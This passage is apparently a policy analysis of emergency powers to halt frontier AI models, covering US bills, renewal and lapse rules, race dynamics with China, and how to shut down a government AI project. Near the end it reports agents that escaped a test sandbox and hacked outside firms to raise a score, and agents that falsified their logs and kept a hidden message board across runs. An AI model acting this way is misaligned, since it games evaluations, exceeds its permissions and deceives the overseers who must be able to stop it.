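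An order would be hard to evade while it lasted. It would cover the model, modified versions of it, and later models trained largely on its outputs. Violations could cost $10 million a day, and people who deliberately broke an order could go to prison for up to ten years. But the order would bind only the company it named, its affiliates and anyone knowingly working with them. A competitor could keep training a similar model unless the secretary issued a separate order, and the secretary could not issue one to a foreign government. Section 8 does not provide for a halt that depends on what a rival does, but each order must state the conditions for lifting it, and a secretary might try to make a rival's conduct one of them.

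### A notice to Congress, but no vote

Under the July text, the secretary would have to send four congressional committees a copy of each order or renewal within three days. The committees would also learn within a week that an order had ended, and would receive a general report at least every six months. Section 8 itself has no end date. The committees would not vote on orders, and to end one, Congress would have to pass a law, which the president could veto.

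The arrangement resembles the National Emergencies Act, but section 8 is much stricter about renewal. The secretary would have to justify an order again every 90 days and publish the renewal with limited redactions. Under both, though, the official who holds the power decides whether to renew it.

| Power | Who starts it | How long it lasts | Who must act to extend or end it | What happens to AI work when it ends |
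|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Export controls** | Commerce Department | No fixed end | The department or Congress must act to end it | A withdrawn model can return |
| **June executive order** | The president | Until revoked | A president must act to end it | Nothing, since the reviews are voluntary |
| **Defense Production Act** | The president | Until a date set by Congress | Congress must act to extend it | A government project can't compel new supplies |
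| **FRONTIER Act order (July bill)** | Commerce secretary | 45 days, then 90 days at a time | The secretary must act to extend it | The company can resume |

Courts would be a stronger check on a final order than Congress. A company could sue in the federal district court in Washington, D.C., which could set the order aside if it was arbitrary or unlawful. The order would stay in force during the case unless the court decided otherwise. Except on constitutional claims, no court could review a provisional order until a final order had replaced it. A halt like the 19-day one in June 2026 could therefore begin and end without ordinary court review.

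The bill would also take some power away from the executive. Section 8 would be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office says this limit applies to "any federal actor". Had the bill been law in June, the Commerce Department would have had to follow the section 8 procedure instead if it was acting on that ground. If it was acting to keep technology away from foreign rivals, it could probably still have used export controls. The administration would therefore have a strong incentive to describe a future halt as a way to keep technology from rivals.

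Section 8 would mostly not cover a government AI project, because the bill excludes "lawful activity of the Federal Government" from its definition of catastrophic risk. A secretary would therefore have little room to use an emergency order to stop another agency from using a dangerous model. This would be a large gap if the government built its own frontier models.

### The revised FRONTIER Act and two newer bills

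The July bill was still before the House Energy and Commerce Committee in early September, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act*. Trahan has since produced a revised version, which Obernolte has not formally joined. The 45- and 90-day periods above come from the July text. Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers*, a commentary for corporate risk managers, describes the revision's main additions as an Office of AI Security, wider incident reporting and penalties connected with near misses. Hashim and colleagues report that the revision still includes a power to block dangerous models but sets no binding federal safety standards.

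The revised bill also leaves stronger state laws in place. The draft that Obernolte and Trahan released in June would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years. This was a default-to-stop rule, because the states would have regained their power unless Congress acted. The July bill overrode a narrower group of state laws but had no end date. State laws could matter for emergency halts because, as the Bureau of AI notes, California officials recommended in November that their state be able to order an immediate shutdown. If California gained that power, a federal order might lapse while a state order stayed in force.

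On December 3, Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act, according to an announcement carried by Targeted News Service. The bill would require a company to get approval before releasing an advanced model, even when there is no emergency. Hashim and colleagues describe it as a full licensing regime that would effectively formalize what the Trump administration already does.

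The two bills give opposite results when officials do nothing. Under the FRONTIER Act, a company can release a model unless the secretary acts, and can release it again once an order lapses. Under the MONITOR Act, a model stays unreleased until someone approves it. A short-staffed regulator would therefore let models through under the FRONTIER Act and hold them back under the MONITOR Act, unless the latter treated a missed deadline as approval.

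A deadline can remove most of a review's force. OpenAI has proposed a framework in which CAISI, the Commerce Department's center for testing AI, would have to evaluate each frontier model before release. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that CAISI could not block a model under this plan, and that the developer could release it if CAISI ran out of time. The strength of the requirement would therefore depend on whether CAISI had enough staff to finish its evaluations in time.

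The third bill is the SAFE AI Act, which Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy had released as a discussion draft by early December. It is the only one of the three with formal support from both parties, as Maloy is a Republican. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before the companies used or released them. The commerce secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous and could also issue emergency orders. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from Jacobs's office, describes the power to issue these orders as "targeted emergency authority" for models that pose "a serious and immediate danger".

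The SAFE AI Act would let CAISI do more than halt individual models. CAISI could make companies set and keep to limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow, or on the computing power and other inputs they use. It could also require a certain level of human oversight, which, Hashim and colleagues write, would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research. These would be standing rules rather than emergency orders, as would the waiting period between model generations that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed. A standing rule suits a risk that builds up gradually because it doesn't depend on a new finding of imminent danger every few months.

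Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect 18 months after it passed, but the secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately. In the meantime, the secretary could stop a model but would lack most of the new standards and tests for judging it.

All three bills leave the decision to halt a model to the Commerce Department. Hashim and colleagues' comparison of the bills does not mention a congressional vote on individual orders in any of them. Sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that has not passed when the current Congress ends in early January 2027. In September, Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) described Trump as opposed to regulation, so he might veto a bill that does pass.

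### Who should have to prove the danger

Anthropic's draft bill, which became public in October, would have made a halt harder to start. The government could block a model only if it posed an imminent threat of death or severe injury to more than 50 people, or of more than $1 billion in damage. The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (2026) reports that a judge in Washington would decide whether to halt the model. The draft's thresholds are close to those in the FRONTIER Act, but under that bill the secretary acts first and a court may review the decision later.

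Hashim (2026, *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*) argued that the draft was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and arguably made a dangerous release harder to prevent than it already was. The June halt supports the second point, since the Commerce Department took two models off the market without first persuading a judge that disaster was near. But the halt also gives companies a reason to want such a rule, because the same power can stop a safe model. After the criticism, Anthropic said it would revise the draft, according to Stanciuc (2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*).

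The Bureau of AI notes that nobody has specified what evidence would count as an emergency under California's plan or the SAFE AI Act outline. Officials would have to work that out under pressure. The FRONTIER Act does better because it defines the harm and requires the secretary to apply any published assessment methods before making a final finding. A provisional order could still come before that assessment. This seems a reasonable compromise if the order is short, since waiting for a full study could defeat the purpose of an emergency power.

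### Orders that end too soon and orders that never end

Ninety days may be too short to fix a dangerous model. A company can add a filter or close off a risky feature quickly, but it may need much longer to retrain a model that deceives its developers, and longer still to show that the retraining worked. The secretary could renew the order, but under the July bill must first find that the company's work on the model "presents" an imminent catastrophic risk on the current facts. A company that had obeyed the order could argue that a switched-off model presents no such risk. The rule on lifting orders early avoids this problem because its test is whether the risk would exist if the order ended. A drafter could fix the renewal rule by using the same test.

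Renewal also depends on political will. The president can fire the secretary, so a president who was close to the company or worried about falling behind China could end the halt by letting the order expire. The secretary would only have to tell the committees that the order had lapsed and why, and nobody would have to declare the model safe.

Some advocates want rules that don't depend on such decisions. In a September 16 letter to Senate leaders, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and other organizations asked for mandatory government safety standards and independent audits. Under those standards, a company subject to an emergency order would know what it had to achieve before it could resume. The FRONTIER Act requires an order to describe a possible fix only if there is one, and the secretary can issue the order either way.

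The opposite worry is that temporary orders will become permanent. Section 8 sets no limit on renewals, so a secretary could keep a model off the market for years by repeatedly renewing a 90-day order. Officials could also use the threat of an order to win concessions that the law doesn't require. Companies would soon start asking for permission before a release, creating a licensing system that Congress never voted for. Lawfare's description of the current arrangement suggests that this can happen quickly.

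Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act offers some protection against disguised licensing. A long halt would require a series of published findings, and the company could challenge each renewal in court. A provisional order has much weaker limits, but the secretary can't repeat it on the same facts. The export-control power used in June has no comparable schedule of expiry and renewal, so the Act would probably make disguised licensing harder than it is now, at least when the government admits that it is acting because of catastrophic risk.

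Open licensing under the MONITOR Act would at least have Congress's approval, and companies would know in advance that they needed permission. But it would reverse the burden of proof. To keep a FRONTIER Act order in place, the government has to show that a model is dangerous, whereas a company seeking a license would presumably have to show that its model is safe enough. This difference could decide the outcome when nobody fully understands a model's abilities.

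## The cost of a wrong halt and of a wrong continuation when rivals go on

Congress will sometimes let a power lapse that it should have kept, and sometimes keep one that it should have ended. For a government AI project, the first mistake is a wrong halt, which stops work that should have continued, and the second is a wrong continuation, which lets work go on that should have stopped. The default changes how often each mistake happens, and a rival that keeps working changes how much harm each one does.

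### A simple model of the two mistakes

The following model is original, and its numbers are illustrative guesses. Suppose a government runs a frontier AI project under an emergency power, and Congress has one chance to renew the power (under default-to-stop) or to end it (under default-to-continue).

| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| *p* | Chance that continuing the project is right | 0.7 |
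| *a* | Chance that Congress renews the power when continuing is right | 0.8 |
| *r* | Chance that Congress renews the power when continuing is wrong | 0.6 |
| *e* | Chance that Congress ends the power when ending it is wrong | 0.05 |
| *b* | Chance that Congress ends the power when ending it is right | 0.1 |
| *H* | Cost of a wrong halt | Left open |
| *C* | Cost of a wrong continuation | Left open |

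The expected loss under each rule is the chance of each mistake multiplied by its cost:

- **Default-to-stop:** *p*(1 − *a*)*H* + (1 − *p*)*rC*
- **Default-to-continue:** *peH* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *b*)*C*

Setting *a* above *r* assumes that Congress has some ability to tell a good project from a bad one. *a* is below 1 because Congress can fail to renew a power that most members want, as it did with section 215. *e* and *b* are low because the president can veto a bill that ends the power.

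Now imagine 100 such deadlines. Continuing is right in 70 cases and wrong in 30, which gives these averages:

| | Wrong halts | Wrong continuations |
|---|---|---|
| **Default-to-stop** | 14 | 18 |
| **Default-to-continue** | 3.5 | 27 |

Compared with default-to-continue, default-to-stop causes 10.5 more wrong halts and prevents 9 wrong continuations. It is the better rule if a wrong continuation costs more than 10.5/9, or about 1.17, times as much as a wrong halt. As long as *a* + *e* and *r* + *b* are both below 1, default-to-stop wins when

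*C*/*H* > [*p*/(1 − *p*)] × [(1 − *a* − *e*)/(1 − *b* − *r*)].

The answer depends heavily on *p*. If continuing is right nine times in ten, *C* has to be 4.5 times *H* before default-to-stop is the better rule. If continuing is right only half the time, *C* has to be only half of *H*.

The answer also depends on whether Congress ever says no. Here is what happens as *r* rises and the other values stay the same:

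| Chance of renewing a project that should stop (*r*) | Default-to-stop wins if *C* is more than |
|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.58 times *H* |
| 0.6 | 1.17 times *H* |
| 0.8 | 3.5 times *H* |
| 0.9 | It never wins |

At 0.9, Congress renews bad projects as often as it would have let them continue under default-to-continue. The deadline then prevents no wrong continuations but still causes some wrong halts. If renewal is so routine that *a* rises to 0.95, the two rules produce the same results. Israel's yearly renewal of its state of emergency seems close to this case.

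If a ban on private training lapses, work resumes, so the two costs switch roles in the calculation. With *p* as the chance that keeping the ban is right, the same numbers favor default-to-stop when a wrong halt costs more than 1.17 times as much as a wrong continuation.

### How a rival changes the costs

If nobody else could build frontier AI, a wrong halt would mainly delay the benefits. When a rival goes on building it, the halted country or company also loses some or all of its lead, which raises *H*.

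Rivals' continued work could raise or lower *C*, the harm that stopping would have prevented. If a rival is likely to build an equally dangerous system soon anyway, stopping prevents less harm and *C* falls. But if the project's progress pushes the rival to hurry and take fewer precautions, continuing adds to the danger and *C* rises.

Suppose that without a rival, the harm from a wrong continuation (*C*) is twice the harm from a wrong halt (*H*), so default-to-stop is the better rule. Then a rival appears that would cause half of the harm in *C* even if the United States halted, which cuts *C* in half. Halting would also give up the United States' lead, which raises *H* by 50 percent. *C* is now two-thirds of *H*, and default-to-continue is the better rule. If the rival would stop whenever the United States did, *C* and *H* would return to their original values, and default-to-stop would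 again be better. One way to pursue that outcome is to make the halt conditional on the rival's conduct.

### How far ahead the United States is

Epoch AI, a research group, combines many test results into one index of AI capability. On that index, every leading model since 2023 has been American, and Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14. In the Hoover Institution's *America and China*, from November 2026, Dan Wang estimates that the gap is six to nine months and that the United States has roughly seven times as much computing capacity. Two weeks later, Ahmed (2026) warned in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* that Chinese models might fall up to nine months behind.

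By contrast, Stanford University's 2026 AI Index found that the performance gap had "effectively closed", with the best American model only 2.7% ahead in March, according to Business Today (2026). The contrast is partly due to the units used, since a small difference in scores can still take months to make up. But the AI Index also found that the two countries had traded the lead several times since early 2025, which contradicts Epoch AI's finding that the United States never lost it.

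Estimates of the gap between AI models can differ even when they use one organization's figures. Epoch AI found that open-weight models, which anyone can download, had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months, or eight points on its index, since January 2026. It also reports that the leading score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, and at that rate eight points would take about seven months. Faster progress in 2026 may explain some of the difference. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the analyst scaling01 gives another cause: companies release models at irregular intervals. Counting back to the nearest earlier model with a higher or lower score than the follower's understates or overstates the gap, so scaling01 prefers to compare smooth curves.

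Seven months is a reasonable working estimate of the lead in public models. The lead in unreleased models could be longer or shorter, and outsiders have little way to check.

### What a two-month halt would cost

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures progress by "time horizon", the length of task that a model can complete half the time, based on how long the task takes a skilled person. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 20, 2026), METR reported that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. A rival that kept improving at that pace during a two-month halt (2/3.6, or about 0.56, of a doubling) would end it with a time horizon about 47 percent longer than at the start.

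The same two-month halt would have lost less ground to rivals in the past. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (METR, 2025) found that the length of tasks AI could complete doubled about every seven months, so two months was only 0.29 of a doubling.

A lapse lasts until Congress acts, which can take much longer than two months. The table shows how some recent interruptions would affect the lead of an AI project that stopped completely, if it lost a month of lead for each month of halt.

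| Interruption | Length | Doublings missed | Share of a seven-month lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Government shutdown, 2025** | 43 days | 0.39 | 20% |
| **Homeland Security funding lapse, 2026** | 76 days | 0.69 | 36% |
| **Section 702 lapse, as of December 5, 2026** | 176 days | 1.61 | 83% |

Congress had not reversed the lapse of section 215 after six years. A lapse that long would be many times as long as the lead. If the harm from a wrong halt grows in proportion to its length, a six-month lapse does three times as much harm as a two-month one. With the earlier illustrative numbers, a wrong continuation would then have to do about 3.5 times as much harm as a two-month halt for default-to-stop to be the better rule.

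The lead may not shrink by a full month for each month of halt, however, because followers learn from leaders. They read published research, study released models and sometimes use distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. When the leader stops, its followers eventually run out of new work to copy. If a third of a rival's progress depended on such copying, a two-month halt would shrink the lead by about 1.3 months. A short halt would probably slow the rival less, because it could keep learning from models that already exist.

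This also creates a conflict between two common aims, widening the American lead and making an American halt slow China too. Willison (2026) quotes Anthropic's Dario Amodei calling for a crackdown on "industrial-scale distillation operations". If the crackdown works, Chinese developers will copy less and the American lead should grow. But they would then depend less on American progress, so an American halt would slow them less.

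A halt could also set a company back by more time than the halt lasts. The leading companies use their current models to help build the next ones, and a company that stops loses that help while its rivals keep it. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) cites a METR finding that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help.

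How far a wrong halt sets a project back depends even more on what stops. Anthropic recently delayed pre-training of its next model, the first and largest stage of building it, by at least six weeks while other research went on. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, used a forecasting model to estimate that such a delay postpones dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thinks this is slightly too low. A lapse that stopped one training run would therefore set a project back far less than one that stopped its researchers from working.

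Time horizons measure only part of what matters in a race, so a 47 percent gain in time horizon does not make a country 47 percent more powerful. METR's tasks mostly involve software, and the 2025 paper found that models did much worse on "messier", less structured tasks. The time horizons are also based on a 50 percent success rate, which is a low standard for many uses. At 80 percent, they were roughly five times shorter.

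A lapse in a government project's authority might not affect the national lead, because private companies could keep training their own models. The lead would be at risk only if the project had taken over the companies' best researchers and much of their computing capacity, or if it did military work that no company was doing.

### The case that a halt hands over the lead

Opponents of a halt argue that it restrains only the careful side. If China builds the most capable AI first, how dangerous it is will depend on China's precautions, and an authoritarian government will control it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on November 30, Amodei (2026) rejects a pause because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first", and because he thinks companies can build AI safely and that it will bring great benefits.

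This argument applies even more strongly to a default-to-stop rule. A government that chooses to pause can pick the moment, prepare for it and ask for something in return. A lapse comes on a date rivals have known for years, and it can happen because senators are fighting over something else. A rival has no reason to offer concessions for a halt that may happen anyway.

A lead also gives a project time to be careful. A project seven months ahead of its rival can spend two months testing a model and still finish first. If an accidental lapse uses up that lead, the team may later have to choose between skipping tests and losing.

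How much this matters depends on what a lead is worth. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but thinks Amodei asserts the danger of a Chinese lead more than he demonstrates it. Bauschard asks how a small advantage in AI models would turn into military domination when manufacturing, energy and alliances also matter. He also asks why the United States would still control an AI powerful enough to make all those things irrelevant.

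Nobody has convincing answers to these questions yet. *H* is modest if a few months' lead has only ordinary commercial value. But if AI soon automates its own development, that lead could become a very large advantage, and *H* could be enormous. Much of the disagreement over halts comes from this uncertainty.

### The case that racing makes everyone less safe

The other side argues that the race itself causes much of the danger. *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, analyzes this idea with a model in which each team has a fixed level of skill and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest skill minus safety wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone.

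A team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe victory at 1 − *m*, where *m* measures the enmity between the teams. At *m* = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at *m* = 1 it considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams know each other's skill and the leader is ahead by *L*. The follower can overtake a leader with safety level *s* only by cutting its own safety to just below *s* − *L*. Its expected value is then about *s* − *L*, compared with *s*(1 − *m*) if it lets the leader win. The follower holds back only if letting the leader win is at least as good, which requires *s* ≤ *L*/*m*. The leader can therefore set its safety level as high as *L*/*m*, up to a maximum of 1, without giving the follower a reason to overtake.

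With a lead of 0.3 and enmity of 0.5, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.6, and the chance of disaster is 40 percent. If the lead shrinks to 0.15, the chance of disaster rises to 70 percent. If the lead stays at 0.3 and enmity falls to 0.25, the leader can be fully safe.

All the risk in this model comes from competition, because a team with no rival would choose full safety. Adding teams can increase the danger in the model, and so can giving the teams more information about one another's skill. The second result is a problem for anyone who wants a treaty, because treaties need inspections, which could reveal that information. But the model doesn't let teams make agreements, which are the main reason to want inspections.

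Both sides can use this result. It supports slowing down together, or making a rival's success less frightening. It also supports Amodei's view that a lead is valuable for safety, because an accidental halt that cuts the lead in half makes the winner less careful. Using the lead for precautions helps, but a lapse doesn't guarantee that, because a project's safety researchers may be sent home along with everyone else.

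Formal models differ on whether slowing down is best. In *To Regulate or Not* (2020), The Anh Han and colleagues found that teams that ignore safety tend to win short races and harm society in the process. In long races, society gained from more risk-taking under some conditions. Both papers assume a large prize for crossing a finish line first, an assumption Bauschard questions.

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that in the summer of 2026 OpenAI's agents escaped a locked testing environment and hacked into at least two outside companies to raise their score on a cybersecurity test. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the breach forced the company to pause training. The damage was small, but Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, worries that a similar swarm of agents could take over the internet within six to 12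 months and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

Harm on that scale would make *C* very large, and some of it might be irreversible. Congress can vote to end a wrong halt, though it can't recover the lost time. If an AI system escapes, Congress may not be able to regain control of it. This is the best argument for default-to-stop. It is weaker if a rival is about to take the same risk or could turn a temporary lead into a permanent one.

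Safety work also needs more time than the American lead provides. In his September essay, Amodei estimated that "even an extra year or two" could greatly reduce the risk. Lifland thinks making the risk very small will take many years of slowdown. A country that is seven months ahead can't take either amount of time without falling behind, unless its rival slows down too. Lifland therefore wants an immediate pause to show China that the United States is serious, followed by hard negotiation. If China seems determined to race anyway, he would have the United States resume as slowly as it can without losing.

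### The proposals of 2026 and the replies

On July 28, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement, "Pacing the Frontier". It asked the U.S. government to help build the tools to slow AI development if necessary, according to Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. A few days later, Willison put the number of signers at 1,324. OpenAI endorsed the effort. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, argues that governments and companies must prepare early because they may be unable to coordinate once they need to.

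Although the statement did not call for a halt, its approach would make a later one less risky for a country by letting it check whether its rivals have slowed down too.

Amodei made a more specific proposal in November. A company that develops a frontier model with significantly greater capabilities would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to improve future models. A government agency could extend the wait substantially. The aim is to stop AI from improving itself faster than people can follow. Amodei also wants the government to be able to block dangerous training and releases.

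Lifland estimates that applying the wait to every improvement from January 2027 would delay the full automation of AI research by a median of about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about 3.5 to five months. He stresses that both figures are very uncertain. A two-month delay would use up a little over a quarter of the American lead, on the seven-month estimate, if China did not slow down as well.

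In response to the objection about China, Amodei argues that America has enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions and has other ways to hold China back, according to the summary in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026). One of these is stricter controls on chips, which Amodei supports. His argument is plausible for a wait of two or three months but would not justify an open-ended lapse.

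David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that large companies would use regulation to shut out smaller ones. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, quote his argument that the big laboratories can absorb the fixed costs of compliance, but the many small custom models that businesses use cannot. They reply that small models can also be dangerous, especially when people can download them and remove their safeguards.

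Sacks's objection is strongest against audits and risk assessments, which cost a small company proportionally more. It is weaker against the waiting period, which would apply only to frontier models with significantly greater capabilities, and few startups build those.

In September, Sacks had made a different objection, that companies don't need the government's permission to slow down (Bolt, 2026, *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff*). They have done so to some extent. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models in September, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI: Pacing 2.0*, and Anthropic has adopted its own waiting period.

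But Anthropic's wait is 14 days, far less than Amodei recommends for everyone. The Straits Times connects the difference to pressure from investors and competitors. This is the prisoner's dilemma that Axios refers to in its headline. Each company might prefer that all of them slow down, but a company that slows down alone falls behind the others. Amodei adds that some forms of coordination between companies are legally difficult without government support. Voluntary slowdowns may still be too short, even though Sacks is right that nothing prevents a company from slowing down.

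Others think Amodei asks for far too little. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares AI development to driving at 90 kilometers an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He thinks the driver should stop and that Anthropic's 14 days amount to slowing to 85. Lifland is more favorable to the experiment. He estimates that a 14-day wait, if Anthropic kept it up, would delay the same two milestones by about two and four weeks, and values the practice it would provide.

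The proposed wait ends without a vote, unlike the halt that follows a lapse. The company can use its model after 60 to 90 days unless the agency lengthens the wait.

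## Ways to write a renewal rule for a government AI project

When the renewal date for a government AI project arrives without a vote, the law can end some of the work and let the rest continue. Published plans for such projects mostly deal with pauses that start inside the project. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) proposes letting any technical employee halt a training run, with increasingly senior approval required for longer pauses. A board with legal authority from Congress would also have to approve each major stage by a supermajority, including the start of training and the first internal use of a model. If the board deadlocked, the project could not move to the next stage, which makes this a default-to-stop rule based on stages of work instead of dates.

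Two draft treaties include time limits. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) describes a joint project of democratic countries under interim terms. Members would have to agree on definitive terms within five years of building AI that can do essentially all economically useful work, or by 2045, whichever came first. The draft sets no consequence for missing this deadline, so the interim terms would presumably continue. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a ban on large training runs, with the United States and China in charge. The head of the agreement's technical body could change the limits immediately in an emergency, but the change would end after 30 days unless both countries approved it.

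According to eWeek's *Bipartisan Report Recommends Manhattan Project Approach to Develop Advanced AI Systems*, a commission that advises Congress on China wants the executive branch to be able to sign multiyear AI contracts. Such contracts would make a yearly renewal vote less meaningful, because canceling them would be expensive.

### One deadline under five rules

The following scenario and the comparison of rules are original analysis. Suppose a one-year emergency power lets a classified project take over chips and researchers from the leading American companies, so that halting the project would shrink the country's seven-month lead over a rival. The power expires in 30 days, but the project's largest training run needs ten more weeks. Several agencies already use an earlier model to run agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own. The president wants a renewal, which 41 senators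 can block.

| What happens without a vote | Who gains bargaining power | How the executive can use the clock | Likelier mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Full stop** | Senators who can block renewal | Report late and make a lapse look unbearable | Wrong halt |
| **Default-to-continue** | The president | Wait while agencies come to depend on the project | Wrong continuation |
| **Partial stop:** no new or larger training runs | Opponents, but less than under a full stop | Start a huge run just before the deadline | Wrong halt for training, wrong continuation for models in use |
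| **Rival-conditional halt** | Whoever certifies the rival's progress | Time the release of intelligence about the rival | Depends on how well the rival can hide |
| **One automatic extension, then a full stop** | Opponents, but at a later date | Finish work during the extension | Wrong halt, but seldom by accident |

If the whole project must stop unless Congress renews it, opponents can demand limits on the project, or something unrelated, in return for their votes. The president can also use the deadline, because Congress learns most of what it knows about a classified project from the executive. Officials can hold back their report until the last week, then offer a choice between unconditional renewal and losing the country's lead in AI. The deadline could also make the work more dangerous, because a team that may lose its authority in 30 days has a reason to skip tests.

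A default-to-continue rule removes that rush. It also leaves the president little reason to bargain, except over money, because opponents need a two-thirds vote in both chambers to end the power.

A partial stop would let security, safety work and existing services continue, so the president could not threaten Congress with an immediate disaster and opponents could not demand as much. The savings clauses for sections 215 and 702 similarly reduced the pressure, so a partial stop might last much longer than its drafters expect. The executive could also begin an enormous run on the 29th day and call it existing work. To prevent that, a statute could exempt only runs that the project had reported to Congress 90 days before the deadline, up to the amount of computing in the report.

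A rival-conditional halt needs a trigger that the rival hasn't already met. In this scenario the rival is already training a frontier model, so a clause that lifted the halt whenever a rival trained one would lift it on the first day. A better trigger would be a level of capability, such as the level the American project had reached three months before the deadline. A rival that kept up its pace would get there in about four months, and the project could then resume with three months of its lead left. A much longer halt would risk losing the lead, since Scher and colleagues estimate that an American pause might last around six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up.

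If the halt ends when the president certifies the rival's progress, an exaggerated intelligence estimate can end it too early, and concealment by the rival can make it last too long. Measuring AI capability is also harder than detecting a nuclear test, especially when the rival keeps its best models secret.

An automatic extension mainly prevents accidental lapses. An extension that needed no vote would have kept section 215 in force in March 2020, when the House was in recess. It would not help much in a real deadlock, because both sides would treat the later date as their deadline for bargaining.

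Suppose the extension lasts 45 days. The executive could then finish the project's training run on day 70, five days before the new deadline, whereas a full stop would have interrupted it. A drafter who thinks this too generous could bar the project from starting new runs or giving its agents new permissions during the extension. The rule must also limit the extension to once per project, not once per emergency declaration. Otherwise the president could get another 45 days by declaring a new emergency.

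### What the law has to stop

The wording of a halt matters because an order about access can take a model away from the public while most of the development work continues. In June 2026, Anthropic received an export-control order that barred foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, so the company withdrew them for everyone. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) mentions no duty to delete the models or stop training new ones.

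A statute that ends a government project would need to cover at least five things.

Training is the easiest to define. Scher and colleagues count any process that adjusts a model's internal settings, including later fine-tuning and practice by trial and error. They would ban new training above 10<sup>24</sup> computing operations and further training of existing models above a tenth of that. Without the lower limit, a project could keep improving an old model and claim that it had started nothing new. Their draft also allows exceptions for safety evaluations, and a partial stop would need the same exceptions.

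If a project's authority lapses temporarily, the rule should normally require sealing its model weights, the stored numbers that make up a trained model, because deleting every copy would make a wrong halt much harder to reverse. Forethought suggests encrypting the weights of an international project and dividing them among the founding countries, so that nobody could use them unless two-thirds of those countries agreed. An American statute could adapt this by giving part of the key to an institution outside the executive branch. The executive would then find the deadline harder to ignore, although weights are easy to copy and a hidden copy would defeat the scheme.

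A renewal rule needs a separate provision for AI agents, because a ban on training or public release would not stop the government from using an existing model internally. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) reports that companies already use AI systems internally, sometimes long before release, and warns that these systems may get less oversight. One high-value internal use is research on more capable AI, so a project could continue its most important work after a "stop" by letting existing agents write code and design the next model.

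*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) proposes giving every agent a named owner, a stated purpose, limited permissions and an expiry date. Otherwise, an agent keeps following its instructions after the person who gave them has moved on. The paper cites a survey in which 82 percent of organizations had found agents that nobody had approved, but treats the survey as rough because a vendor of control tools paid for it. In a government project, every agent should expire by the deadline for the legal power, unless the statute allows that agent to continue.

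If the project is not renewed, the law must settle whether leased chips go back to their owners, stay idle or remain available for safety work. Returning them could let private companies resume their own training, which Congress may or may not want. If the government keeps them, someone has to check how they are used.

The law must also specify which staff will stay to shut the project down and how the government will pay them. If the project's funding ends when its legal authority does, the government may have to furlough the people who know how to shut the systems down. A statute can avoid this by setting aside money for the shutdown when it creates the project.

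### Why a sudden stop can be unsafe

Hastings-Woodhouse notes that pausing a training run is technically simple. Engineers can save its progress and resume later. Most of the danger is in other parts of a shutdown. An AI agent that loses power halfway through a software update may leave a hospital or military network broken. Sealed model weights still need guards, and researchers who suddenly lose their jobs may take what they know to another company or country.

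Agents may also resist or evade a shutdown. Rosenbacke and colleagues report that during OpenAI's internal training and tests between May and July 2026, agents falsified their own activity logs and used a message board to communicate across runs that were meant to stay separate. OpenAI wiped the board, but the agents built a new one within days of the tests restarting. An official who cuts off one channel and relies on the agents' own logs could therefore wrongly believe that a shutdown had worked.

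Security measures can also slow a shutdown. Hastings-Woodhouse recommends disconnecting the project's data centers from outside networks, which rules out a remote off switch. The president would have to order a halt through a designated person inside the project, so that person must stay on the job even if the project's authorization lapses.

An orderly shutdown might follow a timetable like this one:

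| Time | What the project does |
|---|---|
| **60 days before the deadline** | Gives Congress a list of its training runs, copies of weights, agents and computing contracts, with a plan for ending each |
| **Deadline** | Saves and stops all training, and starts no new agents |
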